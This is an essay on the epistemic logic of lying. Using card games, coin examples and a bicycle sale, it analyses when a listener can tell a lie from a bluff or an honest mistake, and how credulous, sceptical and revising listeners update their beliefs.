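This threatens Stalnaker's axioms that people know what they believe and what they don't believe. The derivation for "I believe" requires less, since the seller only has to *believe* that she is not convinced, and she might believe this by luck. Still, it would be surprising if her opinion of her own state always changed at exactly the right minute. The argument therefore gives the buyer a reason for caution if the seller was wavering, but not if she had never looked at the brakes and had no view at all.

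Other critics doubt introspection even in cases that are not borderline. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are unreliable about their own current experience. Many are confident that they see a wide area sharply, until they try to identify a playing card held away from the centre of their vision. He also describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to her students reveal the opposite assumption. In his view, it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she does not. If so, her "I believe" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the derivation cannot start. A similar problem arises with the self-deceived seller, who insists that her worn brakes are new but drops her price for them.

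The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge gives a simpler case. Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he wrongly tells her that she resents her mother. If Kate then says "I resent my mother", she is honestly mistaken about her own attitude. According to the entry, philosophers today generally deny that people are infallible about their minds or aware of everything in them.

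The best reply begins with the fact that people usually answer questions about what they believe by thinking about the subject in question. If the seller were asked whether she believes the brakes are new, she would normally think about the brakes, not study her own behaviour or consult a therapist. If she concludes that they are new, she now believes it, so an honest "I believe they're new" is true. If she cannot reach a conclusion, she can report that too. Smithies defends a related view, the simple theory of introspection, on which being in a mental state is itself a reason to believe that one is in it. Kate's belief rests instead on what the therapist told her.

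This reply works well for beliefs about things like the age of a set of brakes, but badly for resentment, prejudice or anything else that people have a motive to misread in themselves. Even where it works, it shows only that the speaker *could* identify her beliefs correctly by introspection, and she may not have done so. A buyer who relies on it needs some reason to think that the seller considered the question herself rather than repeating what someone had told her about herself.

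### An addressee who only assumes introspection

The buyer can rely on his verdict about the seller if he knows that she is introspective, since knowing it implies that she is. If he only assumes it, he can be wrong about her even when he is right that her report was false. The following model, in which the actual state is v1, extends the earlier one of a seller who lies without knowing it.

| State | The brakes are | a considers possible | b considers possible | If a says "I believe the brakes are new" |
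|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | old | v2 | v4 | it is false, but she believes it is true |
| v2 | old | v3 | v4 | it is true, and she is sincere |
| v3 | new | v3 | v4 | it is true, and she is sincere |
| v4 | old | v4 | v4 | it is false, and she is lying |

As in the earlier model, the seller in v1 believes that the brakes are old but also believes that she believes they are new. The buyer considers only v4 possible. He correctly believes that she does not think the brakes are new, and he assumes that she knows this. Every arrow from v4 leads back to v4, so he is also certain that both of them are introspective and that this is common ground. He wrongly concludes that she lied. Kate's sister might make the same error if she knew that Kate did not resent their mother and assumed that everybody knows their own feelings.

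Positive introspection alone does not correct the seller's mistake about her own beliefs. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada treat introspection as an action, which they represent as a change to the agent's arrows. To make her positively introspective, they add an arrow from each state to every state that she could previously reach from it in several steps. In v1 she then considers v3 possible as well as v2. She therefore no longer believes that the brakes are old, but she still wrongly believes that she believes they are new. They warn that such operations can alter what the agent knew about the world, and this one changes her opinion of the brakes. To correct her belief about herself, she would need negative introspection as well.

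A more cautious buyer would allow that she might be wrong about her own beliefs. If he considers both v1 and v4 possible from every state, he is still certain that "I believe the brakes are new" was false. But she was sincere in v1 and lying in v4, so he cannot tell whether she lied.

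## Fair games: when the addressee knows what the speaker could know

The buyer cannot tell a lie from a mistake because he does not know how the seller formed her opinion of the brakes. Card players, by contrast, have all watched the deal, so each knows which cards the others have looked at, and knows that the others know this too.

### Three players and three cards

Players a, b and c each take a card from a pack of one club, one heart and one spade. Each looks at her own card in full view of the others, without showing it to them. The model has a state for each of the six possible deals. A player cannot tell apart two deals in which she holds the same card. If a has the club, b the heart and c the spade, then a considers two deals possible, the actual one and the one in which b and c have each other's cards.

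In all six states, each player considers the actual deal possible. So nobody has a false belief, and this is common knowledge. This is a fair game in the sense of van Ditmarsch, who says that many games and distributed computer systems start this way. Fairness in this sense does not depend on equal chances. If the dealer had openly let a see c's card as well, a would have an advantage, but the game would still be fair. If a had secretly looked at c's card, the game would not be fair, because b would wrongly believe that a did not know it.

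At the start of a fair game, belief and knowledge coincide, so B_a ψ holds exactly when K_a ψ does, for every statement ψ. The S5 principles for knowledge were too strong for a seller with a forged invoice, but they are acceptable here because nobody is wrongly sure of anything.

Now a says something to b. He has the heart, so he knows that she has either the club or the spade.

| What a says to b | If a has the club (the actual deal) | If a has the spade | What b can conclude |
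|---|---|---|---|
| "I have the heart." | lie | lie | she is lying |
| "c has the heart." | bluff | bluff | she is bluffing |
| "You have the club." | lie | bluff | she is lying or bluffing |
| "I have the spade." | lie | sincere and right | nothing yet |

If a claims to have the heart, b knows that this is false and that a knows it too. If she says that c has the heart, b knows that this is false, but she hasn't seen c's card and is only guessing. If she says "You have the club", b knows that this is false, but she would know it only if she had the club herself, and b does not know whether she does. If she says "I have the spade", b does not know whether this is false. But if c then turns over the spade, b knows that a lied, because players in this game are never wrong about their own cards. None of the four statements can be an honest mistake.

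Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) discuss the game of Coup in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*. The game relies on claims like "I have the spade". Players may lie about the cards they hold, and other players may challenge them. A challenged player who has to reveal her card loses the round if she lied. Since each player knows her own cards, any false claim she makes about them is a lie, so a challenger only has to show that the claim was false.

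Outside card games, the addressee may be unable to check what she is told. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (Gomes and colleagues, 2025) mentions a vote in which malicious participants may lie about their preferences to influence the others. A voter presumably knows her own preference, so if her report of it is false, it is probably a lie. But the honest voters cannot check the report, so they cannot know whether anyone has lied to them.

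### Two conditions for a verdict

Van Ditmarsch holds that players in fair games can distinguish lies from mistakes, and he gives a condition for each verdict when a says φ to b:

- b recognises a mistake if K_b(¬φ ∧ B_a φ), that is, if he knows that φ is false and that she believes it.
- b recognises a lie if K_b K_a ¬φ, that is, if he knows that she knows φ to be false.

He gives no separate proof of this, but supports it by remarking that after such a start, only a lie can produce a belief that is not knowledge.

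The strength of his claim depends on how we read "can distinguish". It may mean that b's verdict is right whenever he meets one of the two conditions. This is true whether or not the game is fair, because whatever anyone knows is true. A bicycle buyer who knew that the seller knew the brakes were old would also be right to call her a liar. The phrase may instead mean that in a fair game b always meets one of the conditions when he hears something he knows to be false. "You have the club" is a counterexample. He knows that it is false, but he does not know whether a knows this, nor does he know that she believes what she said.

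The two conditions also leave out bluffing. To recognise a bluff, b has to know that a believes neither φ nor its negation, K_b(¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ). b knows this when a says that c has the heart.

The condition for a lie requires a to know that φ is false, while the definition of lying requires only that she believe that it is false. This difference matters once someone has bluffed. Suppose that a coin under a cup shows tails, and that b has looked but a and c have not. If c bluffs by telling a that it shows tails, c is right by luck. If a believes c and then tells b that the coin shows heads (φ), she is lying, and b can know this if he has followed the whole exchange. But her belief rests on c's guess, so few people would say that she knows the coin shows tails. Then K_b B_a ¬φ holds and K_b K_a ¬φ does not. The two formulas are equivalent at the start of a fair game, where belief and knowledge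 coincide.

Van Ditmarsch adds that the part of the initial common knowledge that concerns facts or "otherwise positive formulas" persists after every update. Roughly, a positive formula attributes knowledge to people without attributing ignorance to them. An example is that each player knows her own card. The
claim that a does not know c's card isn't positive, and it becomes false as soon as c shows a the card. So some verdicts in the table hold up better than others as the players learn more. To know that "I have the heart" is a lie, b only needs to know that a has seen her own card, and a cannot lose her knowledge of it by learning more. To know that "c has the heart" is a bluff, b needs to know that a still has no information about c's card.

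### The first false statement

Fairness excludes honest mistakes at the start of the game. Suppose that nobody has said anything yet and that a's first statement, φ, is false. In a fair game, the actual state is among those she considers possible. If she believed φ, it would be true in all of those states, including the actual one. Since φ is false, she does not believe it, so she is lying or bluffing.

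The addressee can follow this argument. In a fair game, B_a φ → φ holds in every state of the model, so b knows that if a believes φ, then φ is true. If he also knows that φ is false, he knows that she does not believe it. In symbols, K_b(B_a φ → φ) and K_b ¬φ imply K_b ¬B_a φ. The argument does not require either player to be introspective. It uses only the principle that a's beliefs are true, the one S5 principle that the bicycle buyer could not assume for the seller's beliefs. His three-state model included a state in which she was wrong about the brakes, whereas a fair game has no such state at the start.

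When b says that φ is false, he has to mean that it was false before a spoke, because stating φ can change its truth value. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) studies falsehoods that become true when someone announces them. One of its examples has the form "p, or you believe p". Suppose that the coin shows tails, and that a has looked but b has not. She tells him, "The coin shows heads, or you believe that it does." Both halves are false, so she is lying. But if b trusts her, he reasons that he does not believe the coin shows heads, so it must show heads. Now he believes that it does, and her statement has become true. If he later looks under the cup and checks only whether her statement was true after she made it, he will miss the lie.

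The result extends beyond the opening statement as long as all the earlier speakers believed what they said and everyone heard them. Suppose c sincerely tells the whole table something. If the others believe c, they rule out every state in which c does not believe it. In the actual state c does believe it, so everyone still considers that state possible, and everyone knows this about everyone else. The game is as fair as before, and if the next statement is false, it is again a lie or a bluff.

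An honest mistake is possible even if all earlier statements were true. Suppose that this time the coin shows heads, that neither a nor b has looked, and that b does not know whether a has. Then a bluffs by saying "heads" and happens to be right. If b trusts her, he correctly believes that the coin shows heads but wrongly believes that she knows it. When he tells c, "She knows it's heads", he makes an honest mistake.

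A lie that someone believes has a similar effect. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch model an agent who believes the lie as no longer considering the actual world possible. She may then draw a false conclusion and announce it in good faith, so honest mistakes can occur from then on, as in the consecutive numbers riddle.

*On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) analyses liar's dice, a game whose optimal strategies include lying, and models the players as never believing what they hear. Because a statement changes nobody's beliefs about the dice or the other players, it cannot introduce a false one. The game therefore remains fair however often people lie, and every false statement in it is a lie or a bluff. However, the players also learn nothing from what the others say.

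### A coin that shows tails

Even after b rules out an honest mistake, a could be lying or bluffing. We can return to the coin to see what he needs to tell these apart. The coin shows tails, and b and a have both looked under the cup, at different times. Everyone knows that b has looked, but b does not know whether a has. She tells him that the coin shows heads.

| State | The coin shows | Has a looked? | a considers possible | b considers possible | If a says "heads" |
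|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | tails | yes | x1 | x1, x2 | she lies |
| x2 | tails | no | x2, x3 | x1, x2 | she bluffs |
| x3 | heads | no | x2, x3 | x3, x4 | she bluffs and is right by luck |
| x4 | heads | yes | x4 | x3, x4 | she is sincere and right |

At every state, each player considers that state possible, so this game is fair. In the actual state, x1, both players know that the coin shows tails, which makes it first-order mutual knowledge. But b also considers x2 possible, where a does not know what the coin shows. So b knows that a's statement is false and that she did not believe it, but he cannot tell whether she lied or bluffed.

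If he had seen her look, he would rule out x2. He would then know that she knows the coin shows tails (K_b K_a ¬φ, where φ is "the coin shows heads"), and so that she lied. Second-order mutual knowledge of the coin includes this, along with K_a K_b ¬φ, that she knows he has seen the coin. The second part doesn't help him, because in the table she already knows that he has looked, and he still can't tell whether she lied.

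With one more level of knowledge, a can foresee what b will conclude. Suppose that b saw her reflection in a window as she looked, but she does not know whether he did. She knows that he will not believe her, but she may hope that he will think she guessed. If she knows that he saw her (K_a K_b K_a ¬φ), she knows that he will recognise the lie. His verdict is the same in both cases, but she has less reason to lie in the second, unless she does not mind being found out.

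| Who knows what | Formula | What follows if a says "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| b knows the coin shows tails | K_b ¬φ | b knows that she lied or bluffed |
| b knows that a knows it | K_b K_a ¬φ | b knows that she lied |
| a knows that b knows the coin shows tails | K_a K_b ¬φ | a knows that he will not believe her |
| a knows that b knows that she knows it | K_a K_b K_a ¬φ | a knows that he will know she lied |

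(The first row assumes that b also knows the game is fair.)

If lying requires an intention to deceive, b may have to withdraw his verdict that a lied when he learns more. If he knows that a knows he has seen the coin, K_b K_a K_b ¬φ, he knows that she could not expect him to believe it shows heads, and she can hardly have intended something she knew to be impossible. On Bernard Williams's view, it is enough for a lie that she means to deceive him about her own belief, and she might still hope to hide from him that she has seen the tails. But b can rule this out too once he knows that she knows that he saw her look, K_b K_a K_b K_a ¬φ. So if they look at the coin together and she then says "heads", b has to conclude that she lied if lying depends on what she believes, and that she did not if it requires an intention to deceive. The belief-based answer seems to me to describe what happened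 better, since she plainly said what she thought was false, but b has no grounds for accusing her of deception.

Common knowledge that the coin shows tails is sufficient for b's verdict, because it includes K_b K_a ¬φ, but it is not necessary. In the example of the reflection in the window, b knows that a lied, although she does not know whether he saw her look, and so it is not common knowledge that she knows what the coin shows. The fairness of the game does not have to be common knowledge for this one verdict either. To exclude an honest mistake, b herself only has to know that a has no false belief about the coin. Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge of anything, but b can catch a single lie even if they are right.

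Common knowledge becomes useful when the conversation goes on. To work out what b's reply reveals, a has to know what he knew about her when he gave it, and to interpret her next answer, b has to know what she knew about his knowledge. In the muddy children puzzle, too, more muddy children mean more rounds and more levels of knowledge. Assuming common knowledge at the start covers a conversation of any length, but b cannot work out what a has seen from that assumption alone. In the game described by the table with the four coin states, the players' uncertainty is common knowledge, including the fact that b does not know whether a has looked.

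### Misread and exchanged cards

The result about the first false statement depends on how good b's reasons are for thinking the game is fair. Van Ditmarsch illustrates fairness with a player who first says "I know" that the addressee does not know the player's card, and then corrects this to "I can assume to know". If b merely assumes that the game is fair, K_b in the conditions becomes B_b, and his verdict can be wrong.

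In the simplest case, a mistakes her club for the spade and tells b, "I have the spade." Then c turns over the real spade. In the model with six deals, a is never wrong about her own card, so b concludes that she lied, but she was honestly mistaken. He thinks the condition K_b K_a ¬φ holds, but it does not, because she does not know that her statement is false, and he cannot detect this error through his own reasoning.

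Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch imagine a colour-blind player whose card looks both red and green to her when she describes it. She then shows it to a player who is not colour-blind, and he sees which colour it is. She is not a liar from her own perspective, but she is from his, unless he is aware that she is colour-blind. If he is, he would consider an honest mistake possible, but he still could not conclude that she was honest on this occasion, since colour-blind people can lie about colours too.

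Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch also show how a model can stop distinguishing a lie from an error. Their logic is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not imply every other statement, so they can describe a player who announces first that she has a certain card and then that she does not. In one of their models, she considers no state possible after these announcements. By the usual definition, she knows a statement if it is true in every state she considers possible. Since there are no such states, she knows every statement, including both that she has the card and that she does not. They point out that this model therefore no longer separates lies from errors. To tell which it was, b needs a model in which a's beliefs are still consistent, so that he can compare them with her words.

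A game can also start fairly and become unfair without anybody saying anything. Suppose that a looks at her club, leaves it face down on the table and goes to fetch a drink. While she is away, c exchanges the spade for it. She comes back and says, "I have the club." This is false, but she believes it. What b makes of it depends on what he saw:

- If he watched the exchange and knows that she did not notice it, he knows that she is honestly mistaken. He meets the condition K_b(¬φ ∧ B_a φ), which nobody can meet at the start of a fair game.
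- If he was out of the room too and only sees the cards when everyone turns them over, he concludes that she lied.
- If he suspects an exchange but is not sure, he has no verdict.

Nobody has lied in this story, so lies are not the only source of false beliefs in a game that starts fairly. If we say that c cheated and so made the game unfair, then fairness has to cover everything that happens during the game as well as how it starts, and b has to know that nobody has cheated since the deal.

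### What b does not hear

Private communication can mislead b even when it is truthful. If c secretly shows a the spade, a knows c's card, but b still believes, now falsely, that she does not. If she then tells b that c has the heart, she is lying, but b takes it for a bluff, which it would have been before c showed her the card.

If the private message is false, he may mistake honesty for dishonesty. Ågotnes and colleagues work through an example adapted from the Butterfly Lovers, a Chinese folktale. Mei wants her friends Yingtai and Shanbo to come to a party. Each will come if and only if they believe the other will, and at first neither plans to. Each knows their own plan but not the other's, and this is common knowledge, so the model starts with four states and no false beliefs. Mei then tells Yingtai in private that Shanbo is coming, and Yingtai believes her. Shanbo doesn't notice, and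 still believes that Yingtai does not know whether he is coming.

If Yingtai told Shanbo at this point in the story, "You are coming to the party," he would conclude that she was bluffing, because he knows that this is false and is certain that she has no information about his plans. In fact, she would be honestly mistaken. In the original story, Mei goes on to tell Shanbo the same lie about Yingtai, both change their minds, and both go to the party. Neither will learn from seeing the other there that Mei lied, because by then her lies have come true.

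Shanbo reaches the wrong verdict because he does not know that Mei has spoken to Yingtai. An addressee who notices that someone has spoken, but cannot hear what was said, is more likely to reach no verdict. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki developed a logic that covers both private announcements to a group and announcements with suspicious outsiders. In the next example, b is such an outsider.

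The coin shows tails again. This time b and c have looked and a has not, and all three know this. If a said "heads" now, b would know that she was bluffing. But before a says anything, c leans over and whispers to her. Now b knows that c named one side of the coin and that a believes whatever c tells her, but he did not hear which side c named.

| State | The coin shows | c whispered | a considers possible | b considers possible | If a says "heads" |
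|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | tails | "tails" | y1 | y1, y2 | she lies |
| y2 | tails | "heads" | y3 | y1, y2 | she makes an honest mistake |
| y3 | heads | "heads" | y3 | y3, y4 | she is sincere and right |
| y4 | heads | "tails" | y1 | y3, y4 | she lies, but what she says is true |

The actual state is y1 or y2, and b considers both possible. If a says "heads", b knows this is false but cannot tell whether c deceived her or she is lying. In y2 she has a false belief, so the principle B_a φ → φ no longer holds in every state he considers possible, and the argument that excluded honest mistakes fails. His own beliefs are all true. He is in the same position as the bicycle buyer after the mechanic's report.

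If c may instead have whispered something unrelated to the coin, b also has to consider that a still doesn't know what it shows and may be bluffing. He then can't rule out any of the three explanations, even though the game started fairly and he has seen the coin himself.

The addressee b could reach a verdict even if c could talk to a. If b knew that c never lies, he could rule out y2 and would know that a was lying when she said "heads". If c had instead said "heads" aloud, b would have known that c was lying and that a believed it, so he could have recognised her "heads" as an honest mistake.

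## How the addressee's way of accepting statements decides the verdict

In both the bicycle sale and the whispering example, b could not tell whether a was lying or honestly mistaken. Both results depend on the addressee dismissing the statement and keeping his beliefs as they are. More often, people take a statement as a sign that the speaker believes it. An addressee who does this reaches a verdict, but it may be wrong.

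### One rule for truth, lie and bluff

When a says φ to b, van Ditmarsch leaves a's arrows unchanged and keeps only those of b's arrows that lead to states in which a believes φ. Afterwards, b considers only states in which a believes φ to be possible.

The same rule applies to truthful, lying and bluffing statements, which differ only in what a must believe beforehand. A lie therefore affects b exactly as a truthful statement would. Under one of van Ditmarsch's laws, after a lies that φ, b believes ψ if and only if he believed beforehand that ψ would hold after a truthful statement of φ. Unlike the corresponding law for the speaker, this one does not depend on introspection.

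The rule removes arrows but keeps every state. The better-known logic of public announcements deletes every state in which the announcement is false, so it works only if announcements are true. When the announcement is a lie, the actual state has to stay in the model, even though b may stop considering it possible.

Van Ditmarsch's rule also treats a and b differently. It leaves a's beliefs about the facts unchanged, but her beliefs about b can change because the rule changes b's arrows in the states she considers possible. Van Ditmarsch points out that if a's lie were modelled instead as a false announcement to everyone, including a, that she believes φ, she would believe her own lie, and her beliefs would be inconsistent because she already believed the opposite.

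### A credulous addressee

The credulous addressee always applies this rule. In the three-state model of the bicycle sale, b is sure that the brakes are old but does not know whether a is lying (w1) or honestly mistaken (w2). When she says that they are new, he drops w1, because in w1 she believes that they are old, and only w2 is left. He now believes that the brakes are old and that she thinks they are new (¬p ∧ B_a p, where p stands for "the brakes are new"), so he concludes that she is honestly mistaken.

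If w1 is the actual state, he is wrong. The seller's lie has not changed his mind about the brakes, but it has convinced him that she is honest. She is aware of this because she considers only w1 possible, and in w1 he now considers only w2 possible.

In the whispering example, a credulous *b* who hears *a* say "heads" rules out the state in which *a* is lying, which leaves the one in which *c* whispered "heads" to *a*. Since *c* had seen that the coin showed tails, *b* concludes that *c* lied. If *c* told *a* the truth, *b* is blaming *c* for *a*'s lie.

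After any statement about plain facts, a credulous addressee b believes that the speaker a was sincere. Whether he also believes the statement depends on the states he considers possible in which she believes it. He believes the statement if it is true in all of these states, and takes her to be mistaken if it is false in all of them. At the start of a fair game nobody has a false belief, so the statement is true in all of them. A lie that b finds believable will then give him a false belief about the coin or the cards, as well as about a.

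The rule fails if b is already convinced that a believes the brakes are old, so that he considers only w1 possible. When she says they are new, he drops w1 and has no possible state left. He then believes every statement, including both that she lied and that she was honestly mistaken. Van Ditmarsch calls this accepting a statement "even at the price of inconsistency". Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch suggest their paraconsistent logic as a remedy.

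In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023), an agent whose beliefs have become inconsistent instead replaces his initial assumptions and applies the statement again. If the buyer went back to the assumption that the seller might be mistaken, he would consider w1 and w2 possible, drop w1 again, and conclude that she was mistaken. His new verdict would depend on which assumptions he chose.

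An addressee's beliefs become inconsistent more easily in a logic that leaves out the speaker. Ågotnes and colleagues consider an addressee who is told that he believes p when he does not. Since he is introspective, he believes that he does not believe p, so accepting the announcement makes his beliefs inconsistent. If the model includes the speaker, a buyer who hears the seller wrongly say "You think the brakes are new" can instead conclude that she has misjudged him, as long as he considers it possible that she believes what she said.

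### A sceptical addressee

The sceptical addressee avoids inconsistency by first checking whether he can accept the statement φ. In the version published in 2014, he rejects φ if he is convinced that a does not believe it (B_b ¬B_a φ), and otherwise applies the same rule as the credulous addressee.

If b is unsure what the seller believes, he considers w2 possible, so he accepts her statement, rules out w1 and concludes that she made an honest mistake. If he is convinced that she believes the brakes are old, he rejects her statement. He still considers only w1 possible, so he concludes that she lied.

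An earlier version of the paper uses a different test, in which b rejects φ if he believes that φ itself is false (B_b ¬φ). Under this test, if he is sure that the brakes are old but unsure what she believes, he rejects her statement, keeps both w1 and w2, and has no verdict. Yet in the same version van Ditmarsch writes that such an addressee concludes that the speaker must be mistaken, which is the result the published test gives.

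The earlier test can also make b's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose he has no idea how old the brakes are and is convinced that the seller has no idea either. She says that they are new. He considers this possible, so by the earlier test he accepts the statement. He then has to drop every state in which she does not believe that they are new, which leaves him with no possible state. By the published test he rejects the statement and correctly infers that she is bluffing, since he already thought that she had no opinion. The published test keeps his beliefs consistent in general because accepting φ leaves him with a possible state exactly when he considers it possible that a believes φ.

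With the published test, the addressee b always reaches a conclusion about whether the speaker was sincere. If he accepts a statement of fact, he believes that she believes it, and if he rejects it, he believes that she does not. He can be undecided between a lie and a bluff, but not between a lie and an honest mistake.

The speaker may not know whether the addressee accepted her statement. To represent this, van Ditmarsch uses an action model, which lists the events that can occur, the condition for each, and which ones each person considers possible. For a credulous addressee, the events are a truthful statement, a lie and a bluff. The speaker knows which one is taking place, but the addressee considers only the truthful statement possible. For a sceptical addressee, there are six events, because he may accept or reject each kind of statement. The speaker still knows whether she is lying,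 but she cannot tell from the event itself whether he accepts what she says.

Rejecting a statement can still change some of b's beliefs. For example, he may now consider it possible that a thinks he believed her. Van Ditmarsch retells a parable by Steiner about someone who hears something unwelcome on the telephone, shouts that the connection is bad, and hangs up. According to Steiner, it is then common knowledge that the message arrived but the listener did not accept it. Van Ditmarsch objects that the caller cannot distinguish this from a case in which the listener would have accepted the message.

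The names for these addressees vary between authors. Mousavi and Varshosaz, in *Telling Lies in Process Algebra*, call agents credulous if they accept anything they hear that does not contradict their other beliefs. Such agents are closer to the sceptical addressee.

### A revising addressee

A sceptical addressee who is convinced that the seller believes the brakes are old cannot change his mind when she says that they are new. A revising addressee can, because his model also ranks the states he considers less plausible. Van Ditmarsch gives each agent a set of states that the agent cannot rule out and ranks them by plausibility. The agent knows what is true in all of these states and believes what is true in the most plausible ones.

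The bicycle example needs little change, and the seller's beliefs stay the same. The brakes are old in w1 and w2 and new in w3. In w1, the seller can rule out the other two states. In w2 and w3, she cannot tell the two apart but finds w3 more plausible. The buyer cannot rule out any of the three states. If he finds w1 and w2 equally plausible and w3 less so, he believes that the brakes are old but has no opinion about what she believes. If he ranks w1 first, w2 second and w3 last, he also believes that she thinks they are old.

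The addressee also ranks the kinds of statement a might be making, with a truthful statement most plausible, then a bluff, then a lie. After she speaks, each state in his model pairs an old state with the kind of statement she would have made in it. Here the pairs are (w1, lie), (w2, truthful) and (w3, truthful).

To rank two pairs, b first compares the kinds of statement. He compares the old states only if the kinds are equally plausible. In symbols, for states s and t and kinds of statement e and f:

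The pair (s, e) is more plausible than (t, f) if e is more plausible than f, or if e and f are equally plausible and s is more plausible than t.

This is Baltag and Smets's Action-Priority update, from *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008). It gives new information priority over earlier beliefs. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (2015) develops the approach into a general account of belief change.

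On either ranking, w2 is more plausible to b than w3, so (w2, truthful) now comes first, (w3, truthful) second and (w1, lie) last. He concludes that the seller is honestly mistaken, even if he was convinced beforehand that she believed the brakes were old. His opinion of her affects the ranking only where it does not conflict with the assumption that she is truthful.

If he had ranked w3 above w2, he would now believe that the brakes are new, having given up his belief about the brakes as well as his belief about her. The verdict depends on what he would have believed beforehand on the supposition that she believed they were new, which logicians call a conditional belief. Van Ditmarsch describes a scene from the film *The Invention of Lying* in which a customer with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she concludes that the screen must be wrong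 and gives him the $800. A clerk who ranked the states differently would have concluded that the customer was mistaken.

Knowledge can prevent a charitable verdict. If b knows that a knows the brakes are old, he can rule out w2 and w3, which leaves only (w1, lie), so he concludes that she lied. But the ranking still favours a bluff over a lie. In the fair game where b does not know whether a has looked at the coin, he knows that her "heads" is either a lie or a bluff. A sceptical addressee would remain undecided, while the revising addressee concludes that she is bluffing, even if she has in fact looked.

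Van Ditmarsch defends this charity as common practice in conversation. He also cites observations from psychology that people usually believe what they hear and that detecting lies takes effort. But his ranking is the same whether the speaker has never lied before or b has caught them lying many times. He lists recording past lies as a topic for further research.

### Six verdicts

The table applies the definitions to a buyer who is sure the brakes are old when the seller says they are new. The sceptical addressee uses the published test, and the revising addressee considers w3 the least plausible of the three states.

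| Addressee | b is unsure what a believes | b is convinced that a believes p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | He drops w1 and keeps w2: honest mistake | He drops w1 and has no state left: inconsistent beliefs |
| Sceptical | He accepts the statement and keeps only w2: honest mistake | He rejects the statement and keeps w1: lie |
| Revising | (w2, truthful) becomes most plausible: honest mistake | (w2, truthful) becomes most plausible: honest mistake |

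These results are the same whether or not the seller is lying. Only the sceptical buyer who already believed that she thought the brakes were old concludes that she is lying, which is a false accusation if she is honestly mistaken. The revising buyer concludes in both columns that she is honest, which is wrong if she is lying.

These verdicts are therefore defaults that follow from what b believed and how he accepts statements, not from anything he detected about this seller. If he reversed the ranking, so that a lie was the most plausible kind of statement and a truthful one the least, (w1, lie) would come first in both columns of the last row, and he would conclude from the same words that she had lied.

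Lying games are another example of such a default. In one version of a coin game by Mousavi and Varshosaz, a player tosses a coin in secret. She must announce heads if it lands heads, but may announce either side if it lands tails. In the model, her opponent knows these rules but still believes her when she announces heads. In the model of liar's dice discussed earlier, players never believe what they hear. Both games allow lying, so the difference comes from the assumptions about the listeners.

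A default is still useful if the addressee can correct it later. Suppose a revising buyer is unsure what the seller believes. After hearing her, he believes she is honestly mistaken but has not ruled out (w1, lie). If he then finds conclusive evidence that she believed the brakes were old, he can eliminate the other two pairs and conclude that she lied. A credulous or sceptical buyer in this situation has already dropped w1. If the credulous buyer accepts the new evidence, he has no state left, while the sceptical buyer rejects it because it contradicts what he believes.

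The same difference appears when the mechanic's report comes after the seller's statement, as it did in the original story. Suppose the buyer does not know how old the brakes are, but knows that the seller does. He considers w1 and w3 possible, and in both she is right about the brakes. When she says that they are new, all three kinds of buyer believe her. A week later the mechanic tells the buyer that they are old. We can treat this report as an announcement of the fact, leaving the mechanic's beliefs out of the model.

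A credulous buyer considers only w3 possible by then, so the report leaves him with no possible state. A sceptical buyer finds the report unbelievable, rejects it, and goes on trusting the seller. A revising buyer who accepts the report as conclusive eliminates (w3, truthful). This leaves only (w1, lie), so he knows that the seller lied. He can conclude this despite his earlier trust in her because he had kept the possibility of a lie in his model. He also needed to know that she knew how old the brakes were. If he had considered w2 possible as well, he would now take her to be honestly mistaken.

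### What a third party may conclude

If c knows the seller lied when she said the brakes were new, it does not follow that b believes they are new. In the first column of the table, b still believes they are old after hearing the lie, and his only false belief is that the seller is honest. In the second column, the sceptical buyer does not have even that false belief if the seller lied.

To work out what b believes, c has to know how b accepts statements and what b believed beforehand. Let φ again be a plain matter of fact.

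- If b is sceptical, c can conclude that b wrongly takes a to be sincere if c knows that b considered it possible that she believed φ, ¬B_b ¬B_a φ.
- If b is credulous, the same premise is enough. Without it, b's beliefs become inconsistent, and c cannot describe him as simply taken in.
- If b is revising, c needs only the weaker premise that b did not know that a disbelieved φ or had no opinion on it, ¬K_b ¬B_a φ.

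For example, c may know that b was convinced, but did not know, that the seller believed the brakes were old. The seller's lie makes b think she is honest if he is revising, but not if he is sceptical. Someone who does not know which kind of addressee b is cannot tell whether he now has a false belief about her.

To conclude that b believes φ itself, c needs a further premise about what b would believe if b thought a was sincere. The bank clerk believes the customer has $800 because she assumes he is right about his own account. The revising buyer in the table does not believe the brakes are new, because he finds it more plausible that a sincere seller is mistaken.

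The analysis is more complicated when several people hear the same statement, since one may find it believable and another may not. Van Ditmarsch works this out for public announcements to two sceptical listeners. His model needs seven events to cover the combinations. In it, a listener who rejects an announcement can still change his view of what the other listener believes. For example, if b is sure that the brakes are old but thinks that c may not know whether they are old or new, then after an announcement that they are new, b considers it possible that c now believes it.

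The speaker faces the same question about b when she discovers her own mistake. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) proposes that she has something to retract when she no longer believes her earlier statement but still believes the addressee finds it credible. If he would not have found it credible, there is no belief to correct. The buyer in the first column never believed the brakes were new, so an honestly mistaken seller who learns they are old need not correct him. If he had given up his own opinion because he trusted hers, as the bank clerk did, he would have a false belief for her to correct.

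## The consecutive numbers riddle, state by state

Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle about two numbers to show how players in a fair game tell a lie from a mistake. The players say only whether they know each other's number, so a few states are enough to check what each can conclude. In this example, the addressee recognises the lie but cannot be sure about the mistake.

### Two numbers, one apart

Someone whispers 2 in Anne's ear and 3 in Bill's. Neither hears the other's number, but it is common knowledge that the two are consecutive natural numbers, with 0 included. Anne says she does not know Bill's number, and Bill says he does not know hers. Then Anne says she knows his number, and Bill says he knows hers. The task is to explain how all four statements are true. The riddle goes back to a 1953 book by the mathematician J. E. Littlewood.

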